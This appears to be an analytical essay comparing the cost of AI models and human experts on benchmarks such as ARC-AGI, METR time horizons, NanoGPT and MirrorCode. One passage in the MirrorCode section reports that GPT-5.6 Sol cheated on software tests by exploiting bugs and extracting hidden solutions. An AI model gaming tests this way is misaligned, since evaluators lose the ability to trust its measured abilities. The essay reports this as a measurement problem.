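The search for elliptic curves of high rank shows that a checkable answer isn't enough. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2, and its rank measures how many independent families of solutions it has in fractions. Finding a curve of high rank is very hard, but given 32 independent solutions on a curve, a computer can quickly confirm that its rank is at least 32. The search is also easy to split among computers. Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32, according to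 Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026).

That was fast compared with the previous increase, from 28 to 29, which took from 2006 to 2024. But the searches used a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and they left open the larger question of whether ranks have a limit. Curves of higher rank are much rarer, so with the same technique each new record is likely to need far more attempts than the last. A checker can confirm that a curve is the right one, but only a better search method would find it sooner. For local smoothing, the model's new equation provided a better method.

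## Price records: dollars per solved problem against a human expert

A model's price can be compared with an expert's only on problems that people can solve. Nobody knows what an expert would have charged to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, for example, because no expert had managed it. A fair comparison has to count the failed attempts on both sides and the work of identifying them.

### The cost of a correct answer

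A model that succeeds a quarter of the time needs four attempts, on average, to produce one correct answer. If someone checks every attempt, then

cost per solved problem = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $2, an expert charges $10 to check it, and the model succeeds 25% of the time. A solved problem then costs ($2 + $10) ÷ 0.25 = $48 on average, of which only $8 pays for running the model. Making the model free to run would lower the cost to $40, while doubling its success rate would lower it to $24.

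For a human expert, the calculation is

cost per solved problem = (hours × hourly wage) ÷ the expert's success rate

An expert who charges $100 an hour, takes half an hour and is right 80% of the time costs $62.50 per solved problem. If the customer wants a second person to check the expert's work, the formula should include that cost too.

Erol, El and colleagues (2025) applied the formula to ten models in *Cost-of-Pass* but left out the cost of checking. They found that majority voting among three or four attempts never lowered the price per correct answer. This follows from the coverage formula, because a vote among k attempts can succeed only if at least one is right, and the chance of that is at most k times the success rate of a single attempt. The attempts also cost k times as much, so the price can't fall.

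Voting can still save money when checking is expensive. In the example above, ten attempts cost $20, and checking only the winning answer costs $10. If the wrong answers never agree, the right one wins about 77% of the time, and the price per solved problem falls from $48 to $39.

### What an expert charges

Erol and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to have a qualified person answer one question from each of several benchmarks:

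| Benchmark | Time per question | Hourly rate | Price per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 35 minutes | $100 | $58 |
| AIME | 12 minutes | $45–$100 | $9–$20 |
| MATH-500 | 12 minutes | $35–$60 | $7–$12 |
| GSM8K (grade-school word problems) | 3.7 minutes | $33–$55 | $2–$3.50 |

The estimates combine figures from different sources. For GPQA Diamond, the $100 is what the benchmark's creators paid specialists, but the 35 minutes is how long skilled non-specialists took with access to the web. Specialists might be quicker. Erol and colleagues also assume that the expert is almost always right. At a success rate of 70%, the $58 estimate would rise to $83.

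In tests, o1 answered 73.8% of the GPQA Diamond questions correctly at about 25 cents per attempt. That works out to 34 cents per correct answer, about 1/170 of what a human expert costs. If the expert spends six minutes checking each of o1's answers, at $10 per check, the cost per correct answer rises to about $14, roughly a quarter of what the expert costs working alone.

Erol and colleagues also priced a mixed arrangement, in which a person takes over any question that the model can't answer for less than the person would charge. With o3-mini, an AIME answer cost $2.03 on average, although an attempt by the model cost only 2 cents. An expert who charged $20 per problem and answered three of the 30 would account for $2.00 of that average. The arrangement also assumes that someone already knows which three problems to hand over.

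### ARC-AGI: from thousands of dollars to $12

The longest public series with prices for both machines and people comes from ARC-AGI, ARC Prize's benchmark of visual puzzles. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts allowed. ARC-AGI-1 dates from 2019, and the harder ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025.

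In December 2024, OpenAI had ARC Prize test an unreleased model, o3-preview, with two amounts of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives results for 100 tasks, from which the tokens per sample follow by division:

| | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Tokens per task | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Tokens per sample | 56,000 | 56,000 |
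| Estimated cost per task | $27 | $4,560 |
| Time per task | 1.3 minutes | 13.8 minutes |

A sample is one separate attempt. The samples were equally long at both settings, so the extra money paid for more attempts, not longer ones.

The dollar figures are rough because OpenAI never sold o3-preview. ARC Prize estimated them by multiplying the tokens used by another model's price, and it has changed which model it uses twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, noted a cost of $6,677 for the cheaper setting on 400 public tasks, which works out at $60 per million tokens. For the expensive setting, estimates of the same run vary widely. ARC Prize first put it at about $3,000 per task. In early 2025, it switched to the price of o1-pro, OpenAI's most expensive model, and the estimate rose to about $30,000, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might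 be costlier to run than originally estimated*. The technical report *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) gives $20,000. The current estimate of $4,560 uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens.

A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $11.64 per task. ARC Prize, quoted by Willison, described this as a roughly 390-fold improvement in efficiency. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) attributes the fall in price largely to less parallel computation. The two settings of o3-preview already differ 170-fold in price, and the cheaper one cost 2.3 times as much as GPT-5.2 Pro and scored 15 points lower. At o3-preview's estimated price of $4.45 per sample, $11.64 would have paid for only two samples.

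If the $4,560 figure is right, the price of a score near 90% fell by a factor of 390. In 2024 that score took a thousand attempts per puzzle, and a better model later made most of them unnecessary. But the price of a given amount of computing fell far less.

Prices kept falling in early 2026. Vahdati and colleagues report that by February, Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $1.88 per task, and Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored over 96% at $7.17.

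### What a person costs on the same puzzles

ARC Prize's human testers were members of the public, not experts. ARC Prize put the human price at roughly $5 per task for ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize (2025) reports $17 per task, based on paying testers $115 to $150 to show up and $5 for each task they solved. It believes the true cost of human work on these puzzles is closer to $2 to $5.

The details support the lower range. In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), a web summary of the human tests, 400 people tried 1,417 tasks, with nine or ten people per task and an average of 2.3 minutes per attempt. At $17 per task, they would have earned more than $440 an hour. The same numbers imply that each person tried about 34 tasks, so the fee and the solving bonus come to only about $7 per attempt. ARC Prize must therefore have calculated the $17 some other way.

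Average testers solved 60% of the tasks. The next table shows each cost per task divided by the success rate and adds a hypothetical wage of $30 an hour. Checking costs nothing here because ARC Prize has the answers.

| Solver on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tester, at ARC Prize's price | 60% | $17 | $28 |
| Average tester, at $30 an hour | 60% | $1.15 | $1.92 |
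| GPT-5.2 at xhigh effort | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% | $13.62 | $16.10 |

Both models fall between the two human prices, so whether people or models are cheaper depends on which human price is used. A forum post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, compares GPT-5.2's $1.90 with the testers' pay and concludes that AI has overtaken people in cost-efficiency. Vahdati and colleagues put even the most efficient frontier models at 20 to 40 times the cost of human cognitive effort. The wage calculation is probably the better guide for a customer with a steady supply of puzzles, who wouldn't need to pay $130 for each person to show up. By that measure, people were still somewhat cheaper than either model.

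Reasoning models aren't clearly faster than people either. With 1,024 samples, o3-preview took six times as long on an ARC-AGI-1 task as a person takes on a harder ARC-AGI-2 task.

### The price of one more correct answer

The average cost of a solved problem can hide a very high price for the last few. On its charts of score against cost, ARC Prize connects the points for one model at different reasoning levels. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes these curves as typically flattening as thinking time increases. Any two points on such a curve give a marginal price:

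marginal price = increase in cost per task ÷ increase in success rate

Moving o3-preview from its cheaper setting to its more expensive one raised the cost per problem from $26.80 to $4,560 and the success rate from 75.7% to 87.5%. Each extra correct answer therefore cost about $38,000 ($4,533 ÷ 0.118), while the average correct answer at the expensive setting cost about $5,200. At the o1-pro price, each extra correct answer would have cost about $290,000.

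Even $38,000 is an average over a wide range. If the score rose in a straight line against the logarithm of cost, each tenfold increase in spending added 5.3 points, and

marginal price at a given point ≈ 2.3 × cost per task ÷ gain per tenfold increase

By this formula, an extra correct answer cost about $1,200 just above the cheaper setting and about $200,000 at the expensive one. A customer who could hire a person for even $28 per solved puzzle would have stopped at six samples and given that person the puzzles the model got wrong, provided someone could identify them.

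Software built around a model can buy extra correct answers more cheaply. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) tested a program from the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro propose a solution, check it and refine it repeatedly. The score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% at $0.81 per task to 54% at $31 per task, or about $131 per extra correct answer. That is far below o3-preview's marginal price, which was measured on a different version of the benchmark, but still several times what a person costs.

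Part of the marginal price is wasted, because a higher setting also adds work on questions the model already gets right. Chollet and colleagues describe one ARC-AGI-1 task that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens, while Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

Spending more per task does not always improve the score. In June 2025, OpenAI's o3 at high effort scored 60.8% on ARC-AGI-1 for 50 cents per task, while o3-pro scored 59.3% for $4.16, according to ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*. The gap is only one or two puzzles, so o3-pro may not have been worse, but the results show no benefit from paying eight times as much. ARC Prize also had trouble with timeouts at high reasoning limits. Since the leaderboard counts unfinished tasks as wrong, scores can level off because answers arrive too late, even if the reasoning is still improving.

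### ARC-AGI-3

The newest version of the benchmark replaces the puzzles with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes 135 of these games and a study of 458 human players. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people, though according to The Decoder, using fewer actions than people earns no bonus. In a 2025 preview with six games, the best system scored 12.6%.

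By July 2026, systems were close to perfect on the public games. These entries come from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*:

| System | Date | Score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTeam | 4 May | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
| Tycho | 29 July | 100.0% | $2,986 |

OpenClaw and Tycho cost almost the same, so budget can't explain the gap between 5% and 100%. Tycho and baseline1 each build a working program that imitates the game, test it and use it to plan. They may also have used better underlying models.

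brianpeiris, a forum user, estimated that one person would cost at most about $250 for the 25 public games, based on an average fee of $128 and $5 per solved game. The cheapest near-perfect run therefore cost about 1.6 times as much as a person, or $16 per game against $10. However, developers can study the public games in advance, which the human players couldn't do. The official leaderboard doesn't allow software built for particular tasks, because ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence and not the developer's. It also leaves out any system that costs $10,000 or more to run, which would exclude the o3-preview run of 2024 many times over.

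### Thirteenfold a year

Prices have also fallen quickly outside ARC-AGI. Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (Epoch AI, 2026) tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. That price fell about 47% per quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold per year. The decline was fastest in mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold per year, and slowest in games, at 7- to 10-fold.

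The price of reaching a given score falls fastest soon after the score is first reached. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, report that the price initially falls 75-fold a year, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium until competitors catch up.

In Roodman and Bye's best-known example, the price fell faster than average. Scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond cost $0.30 per question with a model from OpenAI's o3 series, released on 31 January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost $0.0004 with GPT-5.6 Luna, about 725 times less. At the average rate of thirteenfold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold over 18 months.

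The choice of target score may explain some of the difference. Erol and colleagues tested o3-mini, which has the same release date, and measured 71.7% on GPQA Diamond at about one cent per question. The fall from that price to Luna's would be about 25-fold. The two tests used different set-ups, and later models may reach 71.7% for even less than Luna's price. Still, the last few points on a benchmark are expensive when a model first reaches them, so a slightly different target score can greatly change the apparent fall in price.

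Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) finds that the price of reaching a given score falls 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms contributing about threefold. Erol and colleagues' data from May 2024 to February 2025 imply a fall of about 24-fold a year for MATH-500 but only threefold for the harder AIME.

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) gets a much less dramatic result from posted prices for 3,208 models. When Zhu followed the same models from month to month, as statistical agencies do for software, prices fell by about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, they roughly halved. The price buyers paid per completed task stopped falling because reasoning models raised token use faster than token prices fell.

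Zhu's results are compatible with Roodman's 13-fold fall, which applies to a customer who wants the same score every year and always switches to the cheapest model that reaches it. Someone who keeps buying the newest reasoning model gets better answers instead of a lower bill. Zhu's index is also sensitive to how it measures quality. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data barely changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the yearly price change by 0.49 log points, two thirds the size of the quality-adjusted fall.

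### What list prices leave out

The list price a customer pays may be less than the answer costs to produce. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils H. Lehr points out that AI companies make large losses, so investors may be paying for some of the decline in prices. This matters more for the level of prices than for the trend. If companies always charged half their costs, every price would be too low by the same factor, and the yearly fall would be unchanged. To produce a 13-fold fall each year without any technical progress, they would have to cut prices from full cost to 8% of cost in one year, then to 0.6% in the next.

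A benchmark's average cost includes wrong answers but may omit crashed runs, timeouts and the attempts a developer made while adjusting the prompt. For the olympiad problems, one set of prices was three to six times lower than another, partly because it listed only the best run.

These prices also leave out set-up costs. The winning entry in the 2025 ARC Prize competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at 20 cents per task, which covers the computing during the test but not the large amount of artificial training data the team had generated beforehand. Chollet and colleagues describe collecting knowledge and building checkers for a new field as relatively expensive, specialised work. If that preparation costs $50,000, it adds $50 per problem when spread over 1,000 problems and 5 cents when spread over a million.

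For expert work, the largest cost these prices leave out is probably checking the answers. Another reader of the article, Mira, expects the price of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly than 13-fold a year, because that price includes retries, checking software and a person who approves the result. In the GPQA Diamond example, with a $10 check for each answer, the 725-fold fall in the model's price would have lowered the cost of a correct answer only from $13.73 to $13.33.

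## Do longer tasks cost more per hour of human work replaced?

Most of the questions priced so far take a person minutes. On a job that takes a person hours or days, a model writes far more tokens, so its total cost can rise even while the price of reaching a given score falls about thirteenfold a year. Human labor also costs more on longer jobs. A customer therefore needs to know the cost ratio, which is the model's cost to complete a task divided by a human's cost for the same task.

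Two analyses of data from the evaluation group METR disagree about whether this ratio is rising. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) found moderate evidence that it is rising and that some models already cost about as much as a software engineer. A 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong put the ratio at about 3%, with no upward trend.

### What METR measures and what it leaves out

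*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's version of the time horizon. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. The easiest tasks, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password, take seconds. One of the hardest, repairing a neural network with scrambled internal word representations, takes about eight hours.

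A model working as an agent then attempts each task six times. METR uses the same kind of S-shaped curve as in the tests without written reasoning to find the horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds 50% of the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent runs. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

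A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chances vary from task to task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Paying for more attempts would help only with the mixed third.

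The headline horizon leaves out cost because METR wants to measure the most a model can do. METR gives agents enough tokens for their success rate to stop rising, an approach its *Metrics of Agent Ability* (2026) lists as "score at practical plateau". In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), Rein, a METR researcher, puts the limit at about 8 million tokens per task. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, with equal amounts of both, that costs $72. Eight hours of an engineer's time at $120 an hour costs $960. Rein said the longer runs cost at most a tenth as much as an expert, so cost wasn't yet METR's main concern, though he expected very long tasks to become expensive.

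### Ord's lines of constant hourly cost

Ord asked METR for its spending on each model and learned that the totals wouldn't answer his question. METR sometimes spends just enough to reach the plateau and sometimes many times more. He turned to a chart from METR's GPT-5 report, which shows how each model's horizon grows as the spending limit per task rises. Both axes are logarithmic. Ord defined

hourly cost = spending per task ÷ time horizon

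and taking logarithms gives

log(horizon) = log(spending) − log(hourly cost)

so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with slope 1. Cheaper lines lie further to the left. The human line is roughly straight, because an eight-hour job costs about eight times as much as a one-hour job. The models' curves rise steeply at first and then flatten.

For each model, Ord found the line with the lowest hourly cost that touches the model's curve. He calls the point where they touch the sweet spot, because the model delivers the most human-equivalent time per dollar there. Marginal returns begin to diminish somewhat before this point, although Ord also describes the sweet spot as where they begin to diminish. The lowest rates ranged from 40 cents an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human engineer.

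He also marked a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to a tenth of its value at the sweet spot. From there, a 10% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by only about 1%. The choice of a tenth is arbitrary, as Ord acknowledges, but it is closer to what METR's headline figures measure. Near their limits, the models looked much more expensive:

| Worker | Task length | Cost per hour of human work | Implied cost per task |
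|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |
| Human engineer | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |

By these figures, extending GPT-5's horizon less than threefold took about 25 times as much money. Models with longer horizons also had higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord inferred that METR's trend partly reflects unsustainable spending, and that practical use would fall further behind it.

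Ord warned against relying on the finding that OpenAI's newer models cost as much as human labour, because METR had estimated their costs from those of o1 and the true costs might be several times lower. A similar chart in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max uses tokens instead of dollars. Longer horizons still go with more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others is smaller.

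Epoch AI objects that the models Ord compared were all state of the art at release, so his comparison misses how much cheaper the same ability later becomes. If the thirteenfold annual fall in cost applied to this kind of work, o3's cost would drop from $350 to below $120 in about five months. The high cost would then only delay the use of each new ability.

### Larger tasks and heavier spending

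If a model costs more only because the task is longer, as in Redwood Research's earlier objection to Ord, the ratio of its cost to a human's stays the same. The ratio rises if a model costs $4 on a one-hour task and its successor costs $64 on a two-hour task. With human labor at $120 an hour, it goes from 3.3% to 27%.

Redwood Research uses the term "inference scaling" only for improvements that come from spending more per unit of human work. These improvements stop being economically useful once the machine costs as much as the person. A developer can, however, keep moving to larger tasks at the same ratio of spending to human work without the machine losing its price advantage. Redwood Research expects each model's spending to rise in line with task length up to some point, after which further gains become much more expensive. If so, the main advantage of a better model would be that it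 stays efficient on longer tasks.

It makes an exception for the 2025 olympiad gold medals, which it says probably did depend on much higher spending relative to human cost. Even then, the high cost may not have lasted long, since GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score a year later cost $20 by Das's figures.

In a comment on Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling*, a reader proposed comparing how fast costs double with how fast task horizons double. If both double every four months, the cost per hour of human work replaced stays flat. If costs double every three months instead, they grow sixteenfold in a year while horizons grow eightfold, so the cost per hour doubles.

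### The case for a flat 3%

The reply used METR's public records of individual runs. For each model, it selected successful runs on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times the model's horizon, or about 95 minutes to 2 hours 35 minutes for a two-hour horizon. It estimated the cost of each run from the tokens used and divided it by the human cost of the same task. The median ratio for current frontier models was about 3%, or $3.60 per hour of human work at Ord's rate of $120 an hour, and the ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

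They then asked how fast progress would look to a customer who refused to pay more than a fixed fraction of the human price. This gives an affordable horizon, the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a success stays within the cap ≥ 50%

Whether spending was uncapped or capped at as little as 1/32 of human cost, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months. If human work costs $120 an hour, the 1/32 cap allows $3.75 for each hour of that work. The horizon would grow sixteenfold in a year at the faster rate and about twelvefold at the slower one, so the 1/32 cap would barely have slowed progress.

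At a ratio of 3%, spending could rise about 33-fold before it reached human cost, which also leaves room for inference scaling in Redwood Research's sense. For tasks that are easy to check, Redwood Research supposes, as an example, that eight times more compute might double the horizon. At that rate, spending 33 times more would lengthen the horizon about 3.2-fold. METR's horizons have recently doubled about every 129 days, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, so this gain would equal about seven months of ordinary progress.

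### A spending limit is not a bill

The reply's main objection is to the cost figure in the numerator of Ord's fraction. Each point on METR's chart shows the horizon when every task has the same spending limit and runs that reach the limit unfinished count as failures. Ord treats this limit as the cost, but most successful runs cost much less.

GPT-5's successes on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of $1.29, but it needed a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range. The horizon comes from one curve fitted to all the tasks, so successes on much longer tasks raise it, and the limit had to be high enough to cover those tasks. Ord's method divides this limit by the shorter horizon, in effect treating the cost of a four-hour task as the cost of 1.6 hours of work. For a 90-minute task, $10 works out at $6.67 an hour and $1.29 at 86 cents. Across models, the reply found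 that Ord's method overstated the median hourly cost by 9 to 64 times.

This objection is sound, but a customer also pays for failed runs, which may each use up the whole limit. Suppose GPT-5 succeeds half the time on 90-minute tasks, with each success costing $1.29 and each failure $10. The formula for cost per solved problem then gives $11.29, close to the figure Ord's method would give. A person would cost $180, so the model would still cost only about 6% as much.

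Most of the disagreement over GPT-5 comes from differences in prices and data. A two-hour horizon takes a spending limit of about $240 in Ord's chart and roughly $10 in the reply's updated data. This 24-fold gap arises because Ord's chart used o1's costs, while the reply used GPT-5's own price and METR's revised results. The difference between a limit and a bill plays no part in it.

### How far the 3% could be wrong

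Counting only successes favours cheap runs. On long tasks, a model may succeed mainly when the solution happens to be short, and according to the reply, this may be why the ratio falls with task length. Including failures raised the median for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed it little for most other models. At the task length where models succeed 80% of the time, they still cost less than humans, though o1-preview and o1 were noticeably more expensive than the rest. None of these checks shows what the failed tasks would have cost to solve. The analysis with spending caps is less exposed to this problem because it counts both failures and overpriced successes against the model. However, fewer models met the tightest caps, so that trend is based on less data.

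The token prices are approximate, but this can't overturn the result. METR's records give only a total token count for each run, so the author multiplied it by the simple average of the model's input and output prices. Even if every token were an output token, the true cost would be less than twice the estimate, because the average is always more than half the output price. The estimate is more likely to be too high, because agents reread the earlier text at each step, so they usually read much more than they write, and developers often discount repeated input. The author also used prices from a company that resells access to models, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet these were twice Anthropic's own.

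A more serious problem for the trend is that METR has run models inside different agent programs. One kind has the model propose several actions, review them and select the best, which multiplies the tokens used. If older models ran in much more wasteful programs than newer ones, a flat line could hide a rise in the ratio. The author found no data that held the program constant. Token use would have to differ manyfold between programs to matter, which seems unlikely but possible.

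The number of human hours replaced is also uncertain. METR believes its human times are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project, because its contractors start with little context. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* also reports that project maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' fixes that pass the automatic tests on a common software benchmark.

Suppose the true token cost is twice the estimate, every success comes with one equally expensive failure, and only half of the successes are usable. The ratio would then rise from 3% to 24%. If an engineer who knew the code also needed only a third of METR's time figure, it would reach 72%, not counting the cost of checking the work. The 3% figure is therefore a poor estimate of what a particular company would save. The absence of a trend is more reliable, because most of these corrections would raise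 the ratio for old and new models alike.

### NanoGPT: where more money stops helping

METR's *Expenditure Horizon* (July 2026) measures cost directly. It defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a human make equal progress on the same problem. With a smaller budget, the agent makes more progress than the human, and with a larger one it makes less.

METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had six agents try to improve on a record from March 2026, at roughly $10,000 per run.

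GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the training time by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, and the best expenditure horizon was $3,300. If that horizon belongs to Opus 4.8, as its larger gain suggests, the agent had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300. The remaining $6,700 or so added another 0.2 percentage points, while the same money spent on people would have added 2.7.

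This is the flattening curve that Ord described. Running the agent again doesn't solve it. METR suggests that an agent may be able to find only certain kinds of improvement, so once it has found them, a second run has little left to find. But tokens were a small part of the cost. Experiments on rented chips made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, while METR's figure for human work appears to count only labour. A more economical set-up would make the agents look cheaper, though METR doubts it would raise their best result.

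The amount a customer could usefully spend on an agent, however, grew between model generations. The older models had an expenditure horizon of zero, while the newer ones reached the low thousands of dollars. METR didn't test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5.

McFadyen and colleagues, quoted by METR, found that new generations of models improve mainly by doing tasks earlier models could not and by being more reliable, and less by using fewer tokens on the same tasks. That fits Redwood Research's account of models moving on to larger tasks. It is also consistent with Ord's worry, because some of the new abilities may appear only at high spending.

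### MirrorCode: weeks of work for $251

METR's main collection of tasks can no longer show whether longer tasks cost more per hour of human work replaced for the strongest models. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, and METR regards horizons above that as unreliable. Cheating also distorts the results. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), METR says the model had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent program. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the model exploited bugs and extracted hidden solutions, and its horizon ranges from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR scores those runs. Dividing the same cost by 270 hours instead of 11.3 would make the hourly cost about 24 times lower. Copying a hidden solution also probably costs little, so undetected cheating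 would make a cost ratio look better than it is.

MirrorCode, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, has much longer tasks. The model must rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code, and the new version must exactly match the original's output, including on tests the model hasn't seen. Clark (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 completed one such task in 14 hours for $251. METR and Epoch AI believe a person would need 2 to 17 weeks.

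| Human estimate | Hours at 40 per week | Human cost at $120 an hour | Cost ratio | Model cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 80 | $9,600 | 2.6% | $3.14 |
| 17 weeks | 680 | $81,600 | 0.3% | $0.37 |

Even the shorter estimate gives a ratio slightly below 3%, on a task far longer than those the reply examined. If costs per human hour rose steeply with task length, this job should have cost thousands of dollars. However, it is a single success, which may also have been selected because it went well. A single 19-day run on a larger task cost $2,600, according to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*. That would pay for less than 22 hours of an engineer's time, so the run would have been cheap compared with weeks of human work if it succeeded, and affordable to repeat a few times if it didn't.

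MirrorCode tasks suit AI models unusually well because the original program shows exactly what the answer should do. In a comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, a LessWrong post about METR's benchmark, someone writing for METR calls the tasks less representative than hoped. On an ordinary project, an engineer spends part of those weeks finding out what the customer wants, and a model that guesses wrong can spend a lot building the wrong thing.

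The 2026 evidence therefore favours the reply for well-specified software tasks that models can complete. On these, longer tasks haven't cost more per hour of human work replaced. Ord's warning holds better when a model is pushed past its abilities, as the last $6,700 spent on NanoGPT suggests. Opus 4.7 led MirrorCode with 56%, but every model failed the most complex programs, so nobody knows what it costs to replace an hour of human work on those.

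## Faster hardware: what more tokens per second buy

Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours to rebuild its MirrorCode program, and a customer with a deadline may care more about those hours than about the $251. Faster hardware can shorten the wait or let the model think more in the same time. The gain depends on how much of the time the model spends writing tokens and on what limits its writing speed.

### The memory limit

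A chip that runs a language model keeps the weights in memory next to its processor. To write one token, the processor has to fetch every weight that the token needs, and for a single chain the fetching takes much longer than the arithmetic. This sets a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Bandwidth is the amount of data the memory delivers per second. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives 576 TB per second for a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips, or 8 TB per second for each chip. Fetching 50 GB of weights for each token takes 6.25 milliseconds at that rate, so one chip can generate at most 160 tokens per second in one chain.

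The formula counts only active weights because most large models use just a fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them per token. At one byte per parameter, the active weights take up 49 GB. The newsletter item *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* lists the model's speed as 78.1 tokens per second.

A model that size doesn't fit on one chip, so providers split it across several, and each chip fetches only its share. In principle, the whole rack could fetch 50 GB often enough to write 11,520 tokens per second. Real systems are far slower because the chips have to exchange results at every layer, according to Cerebras (2026), which makes rival chips. Each extra chip slows this exchange and saves less time than the one before, so beyond some point adding chips slows the model down.

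Epoch AI's figures support this claim, though Cerebras has an obvious interest in making it. Epoch AI fitted its estimates to 111 test runs on Nvidia chips and found that the chips achieved about 30% of their rated bandwidth. Each step also lost about 5 milliseconds to communication, scheduling and other overhead. Even with infinitely fast memory, that overhead would limit the chips to about 200 steps per second.

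### Batching

Chains that run in parallel can share each load of the weights, as the 16 chains in the s1.1-32B experiment did. Providers do the same with chains from different customers. This batching makes each token cheaper but slows each customer's chain.

Epoch AI works out the trade for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters that take up 500 GB, on a rack of 72 chips. Each of B users sends 8,000 tokens and gets 1,000 back. Under ideal conditions, the time in milliseconds to serve them all is the larger of these two:

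moving data: 869 + 0.5 × B

arithmetic: 1.5 × B

Fetching the weights a thousand times takes 869 milliseconds, however many users there are. Fetching the model's stored intermediate results for each user's text takes 0.5 milliseconds.

| Users at once | Tokens per second for each user | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,088 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 767 | 667,000 |
| 2,000 | 333 | 667,000 |

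Going from 100 users to 869 on the rack slows each user by 30% and cuts the cost of each token to about a sixth. Beyond 869, arithmetic becomes the bottleneck, so adding users only slows everyone down. With 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the rack reaches that point at about 130 users.

The speeds in the table are far too high for a real system. With the 30% bandwidth and the 5 milliseconds of overhead, each of 100 users would get about 124 tokens per second instead of 1,088.

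### Speculative decoding

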